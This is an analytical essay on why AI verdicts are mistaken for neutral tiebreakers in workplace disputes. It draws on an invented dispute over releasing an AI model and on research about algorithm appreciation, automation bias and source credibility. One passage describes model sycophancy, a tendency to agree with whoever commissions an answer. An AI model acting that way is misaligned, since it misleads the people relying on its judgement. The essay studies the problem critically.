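# Why AI Verdicts Are Mistaken for Neutral Tiebreakers in Organizational Disputes

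## What it means to treat an AI's conclusion as a neutral tiebreaker

When two sides of an organization cannot agree, they often use a further opinion as a tiebreaker, perhaps from an auditor, a consultant, or a retired colleague whom both sides trust. Chatbots are a cheap new source of such opinions. One side can put the disputed question to an AI model, get a reasoned answer within minutes, and show it to everybody else. An AI verdict is a conclusion by an AI model on a question that people dispute. Much of its appeal in a quarrel is that a model has no salary or career to protect, so its verdict can look like the view of a party with nothing to gain. Whether colleagues see it that way and whether they would be right to are separate questions.

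### An invented dispute

In an invented case, a company that develops AI models has nearly finished a new one. Its safety team wants six more weeks of testing, but the head of product wants to release now. They disagree about release pace, meaning how soon a developer makes a new model available and how much testing comes first. After two weeks of argument, the head of product sends the leadership group a two-page AI analysis, which concludes that the model is ready for release. In her covering note, she writes that everyone is too close to the question by now, so she asked an AI for an outside view.

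By the time the others open the file, she has already made at least six choices. She wrote the question, which was whether the test results gave any reason to block the release. If she had asked what another six weeks of testing might uncover, a sensible answer could have been a long list, and both answers could be true of the model being tested. She supplied the summary of completed tests and the launch plan, but not the safety team's list of tests still to run. She chose which AI model to consult and asked it for a clear recommendation rather than a survey of considerations. She ran the request three times, and the first two answers were hedged. She sent only the third answer, without the request that produced it.

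None of this requires bad faith. She may have thought the list of unfinished tests was irrelevant, and most people who get a vague answer from a chatbot will try again. But each choice could have changed the conclusion, and her colleagues can see almost none of them. The choice of documents already worries medical researchers. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, set out to measure what happens when a patient describes symptoms in a way that favours one diagnosis. Such a description narrows the information available to the model and may steer its reasoning, even if every sentence in it is true.

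The head of product circulated a commissioned analysis, meaning that a single party ordered it and chose the question, the documents and the model. As its commissioner, she also decided who saw it. If she had hired a human consultant on the same terms, someone in the leadership group would probably have asked what the consultant's brief was. People may be less inclined to ask this about an AI, and that possibility needs examining.

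No known documented case shows an AI verdict settling this kind of dispute over a release, so any conclusion about release decisions based on evidence from other settings is an inference.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

Calling an adviser neutral can mean that it has no stake, so it neither gains nor loses from the outcome it advises on. Both sides in the invented dispute have a stake, because the head of product is responsible for the launch date and the safety team will be blamed if the released model does harm. The AI model has no bonus that depends on the outcome, but the company that built it may well have an interest, most obviously if the head of product used her own employer's model.

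"Neutral" can also mean that the adviser is even-handed, considering both sides' cases and judging them by the same standard. People also sometimes call an adviser neutral or objective when they mean that the adviser gets things right.

None of these three properties implies another. Suppose that the new model is ready for release and that the leadership group consults three advisers. The first is a coin, with heads for release and tails for waiting, and it lands tails. The coin has no stake and treats both sides alike, but its answer is wrong. The second is an outside consultant who earns the same fee whatever happens but reads only the head of product's papers. He concludes that the model is ready. He has no stake and he is right, but he is not even-handed, since he would have said the same if the safety team's papers had contained something alarming. The third is an engineer whose shares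 will rise on the day of the launch. She goes through both sides' papers with the same checklist and also concludes that the model is ready. She is even-handed and right, but she has an obvious stake.

So the belief that the AI has nothing to gain doesn't give a colleague any reason to think that the AI weighed both cases or that its conclusion is true. In the example, the commissioned analysis most closely resembles the consultant's report.

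Neutrality is easy to confuse with accuracy. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) describes how simple interface cues that suggest to users they are dealing with a machine bring to mind "accuracy, objectivity, neutrality, and unbiasedness". Accuracy means being correct and unbiasedness is closer to even-handedness, while "neutrality" could mean any of the other three. If these ideas come to mind together, someone with good grounds for believing one may feel justified in believing the rest. It therefore helps to have a narrower term, perceived neutrality, for the belief that a source has no stake and favours neither side, whether or not this is true. It doesn't include a belief that the source is correct, so someone can think a chatbot perfectly impartial but rather bad at judging software releases.

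Deciding whether a model is "ready for release" involves both a forecast of how often it will do something harmful once the public has it and a judgement about how much harm is tolerable for the sake of an earlier launch. An adviser can be right or wrong about the forecast. It is much less clear what would make an adviser right about the tolerable level of harm, and two well-informed people might never agree on it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people generally accept AI more readily in tasks framed as calculation, optimisation or prediction than in moral evaluation. The person who commissions the verdict can frame a release question either way, and that choice may affect how readily colleagues accept the answer.

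### Four terms from psychology

For decades, psychologists have studied how people respond to advice from machines. Four of their terms come up often in this subject and are easy to confuse.

Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person. The name comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, who showed people identical advice and changed only the label on it, so that any difference had to come from what people assumed about the source. "Weight" has an exact sense in this research. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate, and the weight on advice is

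(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a director in the invented company first thinks six more weeks of testing are needed, reads an analysis that recommends none, and settles on four, the director has given the analysis a weight of (4 − 6) ÷ (0 − 6), or one third. The weight would be zero if the director ignored the analysis and one if the director adopted its recommendation.

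Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: people give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after both make the same mistake. Participants who had not watched the algorithm perform chose it more often than a human's forecast, so Logg and colleagues reject later writers' common use of the paper as proof of a general distrust of machines.

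The same person can therefore show appreciation at one time and aversion at another. A director who has never seen an AI misjudge a release may rely on its verdict, then refuse to read the next one after an embarrassing launch. People in the same meeting can also differ. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both attitudes as dependent on context and notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. In the invented dispute, the safety team are the experts on testing, so the verdict might well sway the leadership group but not them.

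Automation bias is the habit of following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on simulated flight tasks and related studies, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence in front of them.

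The leadership group could make both kinds of error. If the AI analysis doesn't mention the unfinished tests and nobody thinks to ask about them, that is an omission error. If a director reads in the safety team's report that an important test failed, but votes for release because the analysis found the model ready, that is a commission error. This need not be due to laziness. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which some people made commission errors after looking at all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and can affect team decisions, and training or instructions do not prevent it.

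The machine heuristic is the belief, used as a mental shortcut, that what a machine produces is more objective than what a person would produce. *Machine heuristic* (2024) describes it as an assumption that automated systems perform better, and offers a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly an individual holds it. The paper also identified six groups of words that people use for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Expert" corresponds roughly to being correct and "fair" to being even-handed. No group corresponds to having no stake, which hints that people may admire machines for reasons other than their disinterest. People also differ in how strongly they hold the belief, as Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, found among readers of news claims.

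Algorithm appreciation and aversion concern how much advice moves someone. Automation bias means skipping or disregarding a check, and the machine heuristic is a belief that might help cause appreciation or automation bias but is distinct from both. A director who verifies every line of the AI analysis and then gives it more weight than she would give a colleague's memo shows algorithm appreciation but not automation bias. Another director, who has no particular opinion about machines but accepts the analysis without checking it at the end of a long day, shows automation bias without the machine heuristic. Such fatigue is a recognized cause of automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research, that people skip independent verification most when they are already under mental load.

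All four ideas came from research on machines quite unlike a chatbot. Dietvorst and colleagues used "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula, and in their task of predicting how well business students would do, the statistical model and the human participants worked from the same data. The algorithm that Logg and colleagues described to participants did little more than average many people's estimates. Skitka's participants had a monitoring aid that prompted them about gauges and map positions. No colleague with a stake in the outcome could rewrite the question in these studies, choose what the machine would read, and try again until they got the answer they wanted. People may carry over a belief in machine objectivity that is fairly reasonable for a fixed formula to a system whose output depends on the request. Chatbots also give fluent explanations with their advice, which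 the older systems did not. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* observes that such explanations make the advice seem more credible.

### The claim, in parts

The complaint that people mistake AI verdicts for neutral tiebreakers sounds like a single claim. It has at least four parts, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. People think that an AI has no stake in the disputes it advises on.
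2. This belief raises the weight they give to its verdict.
3. The verdict nevertheless depends on the commissioner.
4. The result favours whoever commissions it.

A survey can test whether people think an AI has no stake, if its questions about stakes are separate from those about accuracy and fairness. If most respondents say that a chatbot serves the company that built it, or the person typing, that is evidence against this part of the claim.

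It is harder to show that beliefs about an adviser's stake in the outcome cause this deference. If an experiment found that people give more weight to advice labeled as coming from an AI, that would be algorithm appreciation, but the participants may simply have thought the AI was more likely to be right. A proper test would change what people believe about the adviser's stake while keeping the advice and its apparent accuracy the same.

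Any adviser's conclusion should depend on the question and documents provided, so it is trivially true that an AI's verdict depends on who commissions it. This dependence matters when the verdict also changes with factors that have no bearing on whether the product is ready, such as who is asking, what that person hopes to hear, or which of two equivalent wordings the request uses. The relevant tests hold the facts of the case fixed and vary these factors.

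A model's conclusions might change with the wording of the question without favouring the asker, or might even go against the asker. Favour can enter in two ways. The model may be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with the views or wishes of the person it is answering. Even if it isn't, the commissioner may slant the result by choosing the documents or by forwarding only the one answer out of three that helped. Fixing the model would address only the sycophancy.

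The harm depends on whether AI verdicts favour the person who commissioned them, and on whether and why colleagues defer to them. If people defer to the verdicts as neutral but the verdicts don't favour the commissioner, the deference does no special damage in a dispute, whatever other mistakes it leads to. If the verdicts do favour the commissioner but colleagues already discount them, the head of product's two pages are no more persuasive than a memo under her own name would have been. If colleagues instead trust these slanted verdicts because they think AI is accurate, rather than disinterested, the commissioner gains just as much as if they thought it neutral. But reminding the leadership group that the head of product has a stake in the launch might then change few minds, since the AI's lack of a stake was never their reason for trusting it.

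## Theories of why a machine's conclusion looks disinterested

People wanted judgements free of anyone's hopes or interests long before chatbots existed. Four lines of research might explain why an AI verdict seems disinterested: the history of science, the psychology of persuasion, the study of management consultants, and recent writing about chatbots. Most of this work concerns cameras, cost tables or consulting reports, so it applies only loosely to a dispute over a software release.

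### Objectivity as the absence of a person

Nineteenth-century scientists admired machines mainly for removing human judgement, not for their accuracy. "The Image of Objectivity" (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces this view through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books that taught anatomists or botanists what a typical liver or flower looked like. Earlier atlas makers openly chose and idealized their specimens, and thought this judgement made an atlas worth having. Later in the century, their successors came to see it as a temptation, because a scientist attached to a theory might draw what the theory required. Cameras and self-recording instruments seemed to avoid this problem, since they didn't tire and had no theory to favour. Daston and Galison call the resulting ideal mechanical objectivity, and write that machines offered "freedom from will".

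The ideal rests on the idea that an observer's will to see a particular result spoils the observation. A machine has no will, so its record is free of that fault, however crude it may be. Even the machine's inability to judge counted in its favour, because it meant the machine couldn't interfere with the result. If colleagues think about an AI verdict in this way, it should look most disinterested when it resembles an instrument reading, such as a risk score computed from test results, and less so when the model visibly weighs one consideration against another.

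A chatbot fits the ideal of mechanical objectivity badly. To say whether a product is ready for release, it has to decide which failed tests matter, the kind of interpretation the atlas makers hoped cameras would avoid. Daston and Galison's later book, *Objectivity* (2007), contrasts the mechanical ideal with trained judgement, which relies on an expert's practised eye. Two pages of argument about a release are much more like an expert's opinion than a photograph. Mechanical objectivity can therefore explain trust in chatbots only if people extend to them the reputation of simpler machines, and a history of atlases can't show whether they do.

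Theodore Porter, another historian of science, found a similar wish for impersonality in government offices and traced it to distrust. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*. Officials can simply decide when nobody questions their judgement, but when powerful outsiders suspect them of acting arbitrarily, they turn to explicit rules and calculations so that their decisions appear to come from the method rather than from them.

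Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorize construction. Railways and electricity companies, which resented public canals and dams, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures, and the Corps had to explain its methods in increasing detail. Economists later gained what Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", influencing such decisions because people assumed they were only following rules.

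On this account, the head of product in the invented company would turn to an AI verdict once her colleagues stopped trusting her judgement. Porter thinks informal judgement works best in close-knit groups, so the verdict should also carry more weight with a distant board than with her close colleagues. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) gives the account some support. In that study of content moderation, users who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive toward machines. But moderating online posts is very different from settling a dispute between colleagues, and the finding is only a correlation.

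In Porter's account, people need only distrust officials more than they distrust a procedure, so his theory can still apply when many people distrust AI as well. People may also keep using a procedure when they know its faults. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes practitioners who privately know about the errors and pitfalls in their numbers while their discipline keeps up a public face of impersonal objectivity. Heavy users of chatbots might likewise know that the models err and still circulate the models' verdicts. There must be some limit to this, however. *The Greatest Number*, a Triple Canopy essay that connects Porter's history to algorithms, observes that confidence in institutions claiming objectivity is declining. Where that is happening, the claim itself may arouse suspicion.

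Porter's own material contains a more serious difficulty. In the 1930s the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them was to depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. But the calculations didn't settle the dispute, because each agency used its own method and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade.

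Two factions that each had a chatbot would be in much the same position, and worse off in one respect. An opponent who reruns a cost-benefit formula on the same figures gets the same answer, but Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors* that identical requests to a language model can produce different answers.

### A speaker with nothing to gain

According to source-credibility theory, listeners consider both whether a speaker is in a position to know the truth and whether the speaker would tell it. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who studied persuasion at Yale in the mid-twentieth century, called the first expertise and the second trustworthiness. If a speaker gains from being believed, listeners have a reason to discount what the speaker says, even if the speaker is an expert.

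A speaker's stake in a claim can greatly reduce how much it should persuade a listener. Suppose a director thinks a new model is as likely to be ready as not. An engineer with no stake would call it ready 90% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. If he says it's ready, the director should raise the probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A second engineer knows just as much but gets a bonus at launch. She would call it ready 95% of the time if it were, and 70% of the time if it weren't. If she says it's ready, the director should raise the probability only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.7), or about 58%.

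An engineer's bonus makes her "ready" less informative because she would so often say it when it was false. An AI model has no bonus or other visible motive, so the director may treat its verdict like that of an engineer without a bonus, and not ask how often the AI calls unfinished products ready. The theory also applies to heavy users who know that AI errs. Their experience should lower their estimate of its competence, but it gives them no reason to think that it is biased toward a particular answer.

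The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are objective. According to the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who proposed it, a machine-like interface is enough to trigger it, so people don't need to reason about motives. Sundar used the idea to explain an experiment in which people rated identical online news stories more highly when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. The shortcut should weaken as an interface becomes more human, so a chatbot with a name and a warm manner ought to seem less objective than one that prints plain text.

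In the same experiment, however, participants liked the stories best when they believed other readers had chosen them. Sundar attributes this to a separate shortcut, following the crowd. Even so, a source made up of people can outdo a machine, so the absence of humans can't be the only reason people favor a source.

Research on discrimination comes closer to the question of motive. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and traced the difference to people attributing less ill intention to algorithms. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people, including members of stigmatized groups, expect algorithms to treat everyone equally more often than humans do. Both results suggest that machines seem less prejudiced than people, but Bonezzi and Ostinelli's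 finding concerns equal treatment rather than motive, and lacking prejudice is different from having no stake in the outcome. Someone can believe that a hiring algorithm has nothing against women and still suspect that it serves the company that bought it.

An experiment on airline bookings is similarly ambiguous. In the 2019 paper *Machine heuristic*, 160 participants gave their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. They may have thought that a machine has no wish to steal a card number, but they may equally have thought that it would store the number more securely, which is a belief about competence.

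Other evidence suggests the heuristic is far from universal. In *Man vs. Machine?*, Tandoc, Lim and Wu told 420 people in Singapore that a news article was written by an algorithm, a human or both, and found no overall difference in how credible they considered the source. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* describes both positive and negative versions of the heuristic, and fear of AI is among the traits that help predict which one a person uses.

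*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 US adults in which 67% expressed concern about the fairness of algorithmic decisions. The survey predates today's chatbots and covered uses such as finance and criminal justice. Still, concern about fairness is different from concern about mistakes, so a defender of source-credibility theory can't simply treat it as a doubt about competence.

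### A report that managers can point to

Source credibility and the machine heuristic both assume that the audience believes the adviser is impartial. Research on consultants suggests that a manager may not need that belief. Managers sometimes hire consultants to support a decision they already favour, which organizational researchers call legitimation. In the cynical version, from a comment piece in The Independent, consultants reassure shareholders about what the board wants to do and take the blame when staff or unions object.

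Suppose a manager prefers one option, but a memo from her would look self-serving. She hires an outside firm and sets its task, and the firm's report recommends her option. She can now cite the report, and anyone who objects has to explain why the firm is wrong as well as why she is. This works even if her opponents privately think the firm wrote what she paid for, as long as they find it awkward to reject the report in front of others.

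A writer in The MJ, a British trade magazine for local government, describes two neighbouring councils that carried out the same exercise with different consultants. One report favoured transferring the council's public housing to a housing association, and the other favoured keeping it. The writer attributes the difference mainly to the leaders' ideological preferences and to how much tenants trusted their landlord. Tenants' trust is a legitimate reason for two councils to reach different conclusions, so the story doesn't prove that either consultant slanted its report to suit the council.

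Consultants in this role may also be fairer than the cynical account allows. *Consultants as legitimizers* (Bouwmeester and van Werven, 2011) compares two reports on each of four public-sector decisions, one by a consultant who was legitimizing the decision and one by a devil's advocate, and draws on interviews with the people who wrote them. The legitimizers knew that people might see them as hired guns, so they made their methods transparent and their arguments balanced, because a report that stakeholders dismiss can't legitimize anything. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that human consultants are restrained by the need to earn some credibility before they can be useful.

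An AI analysis could serve the same purpose at almost no cost. The model has no professional reputation to protect by refusing a loaded question. It can also produce balanced prose without a transparent method, whereas the consultants Bouwmeester and van Werven studied offered both.

However, the low price may make an AI analysis less useful for legitimating a decision. According to The Independent, boards hire McKinsey partly because investors expect to see its name behind a strategic move. An analysis that anyone can get quickly confers little prestige, and the safety team can get one too. A chatbot is also hard to blame. Bertina and Shakeri argue that responsibility for its advice is so dispersed among developers, service providers and users that no single party clearly answers for it. That might help a manager deflect criticism, or it might leave her as the only person to criticize. If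 legitimation is the main explanation, AI verdicts should appear more often in internal arguments than in decisions that a company has to defend to investors.

### The manner of the text

The remaining explanation is the way chatbots write, which Bertina and Shakeri say creates an "illusion of neutrality and consensus." Answers have an encyclopedic tone, refer often to research, and are framed as summaries of existing views. They also carry no sign of the writer's race, gender or class or, one could add, job title or career. Readers usually can't check the quality of advice directly, so they judge it by its presentation. When nothing in the presentation suggests a side, they take the text for the view that any reasonable person would hold.

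Bertina and Shakeri propose this argument without testing it, and they say that much of their account still needs systematic testing. They cite an earlier experiment in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as more balanced and more complete, yet they still preferred to take their own problems to a human. Readers evidently notice when advice is balanced, but they may not defer to it for that reason.

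Balance is also a poor guide to independence. In *Economic Advice and Rhetoric*, Bouwmeester compared economic advice from consultants and academics and found the academics' arguments less balanced. Readers who assumed that a balanced report came from an author without a client would often have been wrong.

Heavy users are a bigger problem for this explanation than for Porter's or for legitimation. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day learns that the model writes in the same measured way about everything, including things it gets wrong, so the style should lose its effect. If experienced users remain as impressed as newcomers, something other than the style is probably responsible.

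### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true of the same reader, but they predict different reactions to small changes. A researcher could give every director in the invented company the same two-page analysis and tell half of them that the AI's maker will profit from the launch. If trust falls sharply in that half, the directors had been relying on the absence of a motive, as source-credibility theory holds. The machine heuristic predicts a smaller fall, because the source is still a machine.

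The researcher could isolate the effect of style by attributing the same words to a human analyst who has no stake and a similar record. If the analysis persuades the directors just as well, the style was enough to persuade them. They were responding to the belief that a machine wrote it if it persuades them less under the analyst's name.

Another change would be to show the directors that the model gave three different answers to the same request. Under both mechanical objectivity and Porter's account, this should make the model look much less disinterested, because it reveals room for the choice that an impersonal procedure is supposed to remove. But this test would be harder to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself also looks less competent.

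To test the legitimation theory, a researcher would compare what directors believe with what they do. The researcher would ask each director privately, before and after reading the analysis, how likely it is that the model is ready, then record what they say in the meeting and how they vote. The private estimates should change if the analysis influences directors because they see it as neutral. If directors use it as a report to point to, their votes may change while their estimates hardly do.

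## Experiments on how much weight people give to AI advice

Most experiments on advice measure its weight, meaning how far a participant moves from a first estimate toward the advice. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is generally to move halfway, a weight of 0.5, but Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30–35% of the way. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes similar underuse in newer research. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, and found that only information suggesting the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it. An "AI" label could therefore persuade people by suggesting quality, whatever they think of the AI's motives.

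### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues changed only the label on the advice, attributing it either to an algorithm or to people. In the first three experiments, the advice was an average of many earlier participants' guesses, so both labels were truthful. In all three, participants gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight, "algorithm" | Weight, "people" |
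|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, with one other participant as the human source | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, with one person as the human source and an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

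These differences are reliable but modest. In the first experiment, where the advice was 163 pounds, someone who first guessed 150 would have revised that to about 156 with the algorithm label and 154 without it. In the last experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people, so they should have almost entirely given up their own guesses, but they moved only a third of the way toward the advice.

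The dating result surprised specialists. The 119 academic researchers who predicted it, recruited mainly through a professional society for the study of judgement and decision making, expected human advice to outweigh the algorithm's by 0.14. People also preferred the algorithm when they could compare the two sources directly, with 39 of another 52 participants choosing to hear from it rather than from a fellow participant.

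Participants in these experiments probably preferred the algorithm because they expected it to be accurate. In a later experiment, participants did report more confidence in an algorithm's estimate than in a person's. The algorithm's lack of a stake can hardly explain the preference, because the anonymous strangers also had nothing to gain by misleading anyone about a man's weight or a song's chart position.

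### Experts and people with a view of their own

The preference for an algorithm weakened when participants could choose their own estimate instead. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any information about the state, each participant chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, and when it was their own, 66% still did. But these participants had not yet formed an opinion about the state, whereas directors who have argued about a release for two weeks already have an opinion and have probably defended it in front of colleagues.

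Expertise made a larger difference. The same researchers gave four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The questions covered a person's weight, Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over cyber attacks, and when Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

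The experts also discounted other people's advice heavily, so this result may not reflect a particular distrust of machines. The two groups differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were older on average. If the pattern holds in the invented company, the safety team would resist an outside consultant's advice almost as firmly as the AI analysis.

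### Watching the machine make mistakes

Participants in those experiments couldn't see how well the algorithm performed, so Dietvorst and colleagues let some people see this before choosing whether to rely on one. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and used eight facts about each business student to predict how well the student had done. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

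Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although the human forecasters' errors in this task were 15–29% larger than the model's. The same effect appeared in a task about airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when 354 participants had to choose between the model and another person, so wounded pride can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better, yet they were among those least likely to choose it.

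In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes didn't reliably lower participants' confidence in themselves.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found a milder version of this penalty. In three preregistered experiments, 1,500 participants estimated the size of a crowd in a photograph, then saw advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, people gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as the algorithm's, and a further 0.04 for hard pictures. In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. This bad advice lost 0.11 of its weight when it came from the crowd and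 a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm.

In that study, people relied on the algorithm most when the question was hard, as release decisions are. But their task, counting the people in a crowded photograph, had a correct answer, so the result gives little guidance on how colleagues would treat advice about how much harm is tolerable.

Aversion also depends on people seeing the AI make errors, and a release decision rarely reveals any. If the company launches now and nothing bad happens, nobody learns what six more weeks of testing would have found. The directors have surely seen chatbots make mistakes elsewhere, perhaps in a travel plan or a piece of code. It is unclear whether those mistakes would make them trust a verdict on a release less, because people in these experiments saw errors on the same task they then had to decide about.

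### Language models against human experts

In newer experiments with language models, AI advice has less of an advantage over human advice, perhaps because the experiments often compare it with advice from a better human. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which people made forecasts and then saw advice, reports an average weight of 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion. When participants saw advice from both a personal AI and a company's AI, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

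*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Each participant read health advice to a fictional patient, attributed to a human nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They also agreed more strongly that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice, and they rated the human nurse as more competent and more benevolent. They did not see the AI advice as less politically biased.

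The source mattered about as much as whether the advice matched common sense. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, and the gap was wider for a patient with chest pain than for a question about eggs and cholesterol. Directors may therefore give the most weight to an AI verdict when they already found its conclusion plausible. Participants who were sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18).

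Much of the apparent conflict between appreciation and aversion may come from differences in whom the AI was compared with. People favored the algorithm over anonymous members of the public, but they favored language models only about as much as an expert forecaster and less than a nurse. In the invented dispute, the alternative to the AI verdict is the judgment of a safety team that has expertise but also a stake in the outcome. None of these comparisons included an expert with a stake, so we can't tell from them how much of the experts' advantage a stake would remove.

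The preference for human advice also depends on whether people have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis of earlier studies that tested this difference. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow a recommendation, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated its content. The preference for humans weakened when the decision had little personal relevance, which may help explain why Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in tasks where participants could lose at most a small prize.

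The health experiment doesn't fit this division well, because its participants were evaluating advice to somebody else and still favoured the nurse. But if the division holds in companies, an AI analysis would impress staff who only read it more than directors who have to vote. It could then change what people in the company think is reasonable without changing many votes.

People can also prefer AI advice without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation with a language model or another person, and they preferred the model's advice. But the two groups' final donations did not differ from each other or from those of people who received no advice. Only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, but excluding those who doubted it did not change the main results.

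Evidence on moral questions is mixed. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants read justifications for choices without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. For personal moral dilemmas, they agreed more often with the model's justifications. Yet in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with justifications they believed a model had written. This could reflect prejudice against AI, but participants guessed the source themselves and may have attributed justifications to a model because they disliked them. Their guesses were also unreliable, since *A moral Turing test* (2026) puts the accuracy of such guesses above chance but below 75%.

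Hüholt (2026) found that people delegated a moral decision more readily to an AI than to a human. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that when an AI gave reasons for its moral opinions, people conformed to them about as much as to humans' opinions, although groups of roughly 40 people are too small to establish that the two were equal.

*Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports two studies in Japan in which people strongly preferred human adjudicators for disputes about personal relationships and were more accepting of AI for institutional and procedural ones. A release dispute looks procedural, but after two weeks of argument it may feel personal to the people involved.

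### When the advice is wrong

Weight on advice measures how far people move toward a stated answer, so it can capture commission errors but not omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine never mentioned it.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and bias, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide limited attention. For example, someone who thinks a machine is monitoring a gauge looks elsewhere. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found similar over-reliance on software that advises doctors.

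Recent medical studies have measured how often professionals make commission errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, it led the expert to abandon a correct answer. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, because the error is possible only in those cases. Time pressure made the experts' estimates worse but didn't make the error more common.

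Language models can persuade doctors of both good and bad answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer. They resisted 92% of its incorrect recommendations when they judged that no source supported the answer, but only 35% when they judged that at least one did. Their uptake of correct recommendations was 34% in the first case and 77% in the second. Physicians who were already convinced by an answer may have judged its sources more generously, which could explain some of these differences. Even so, citations seem to have made doctors less critical of the wrong answers.

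If the head of product's analysis draws only on the completed tests she supplied, a director could check every citation, find each one accurate, and still know nothing about the remaining tests.

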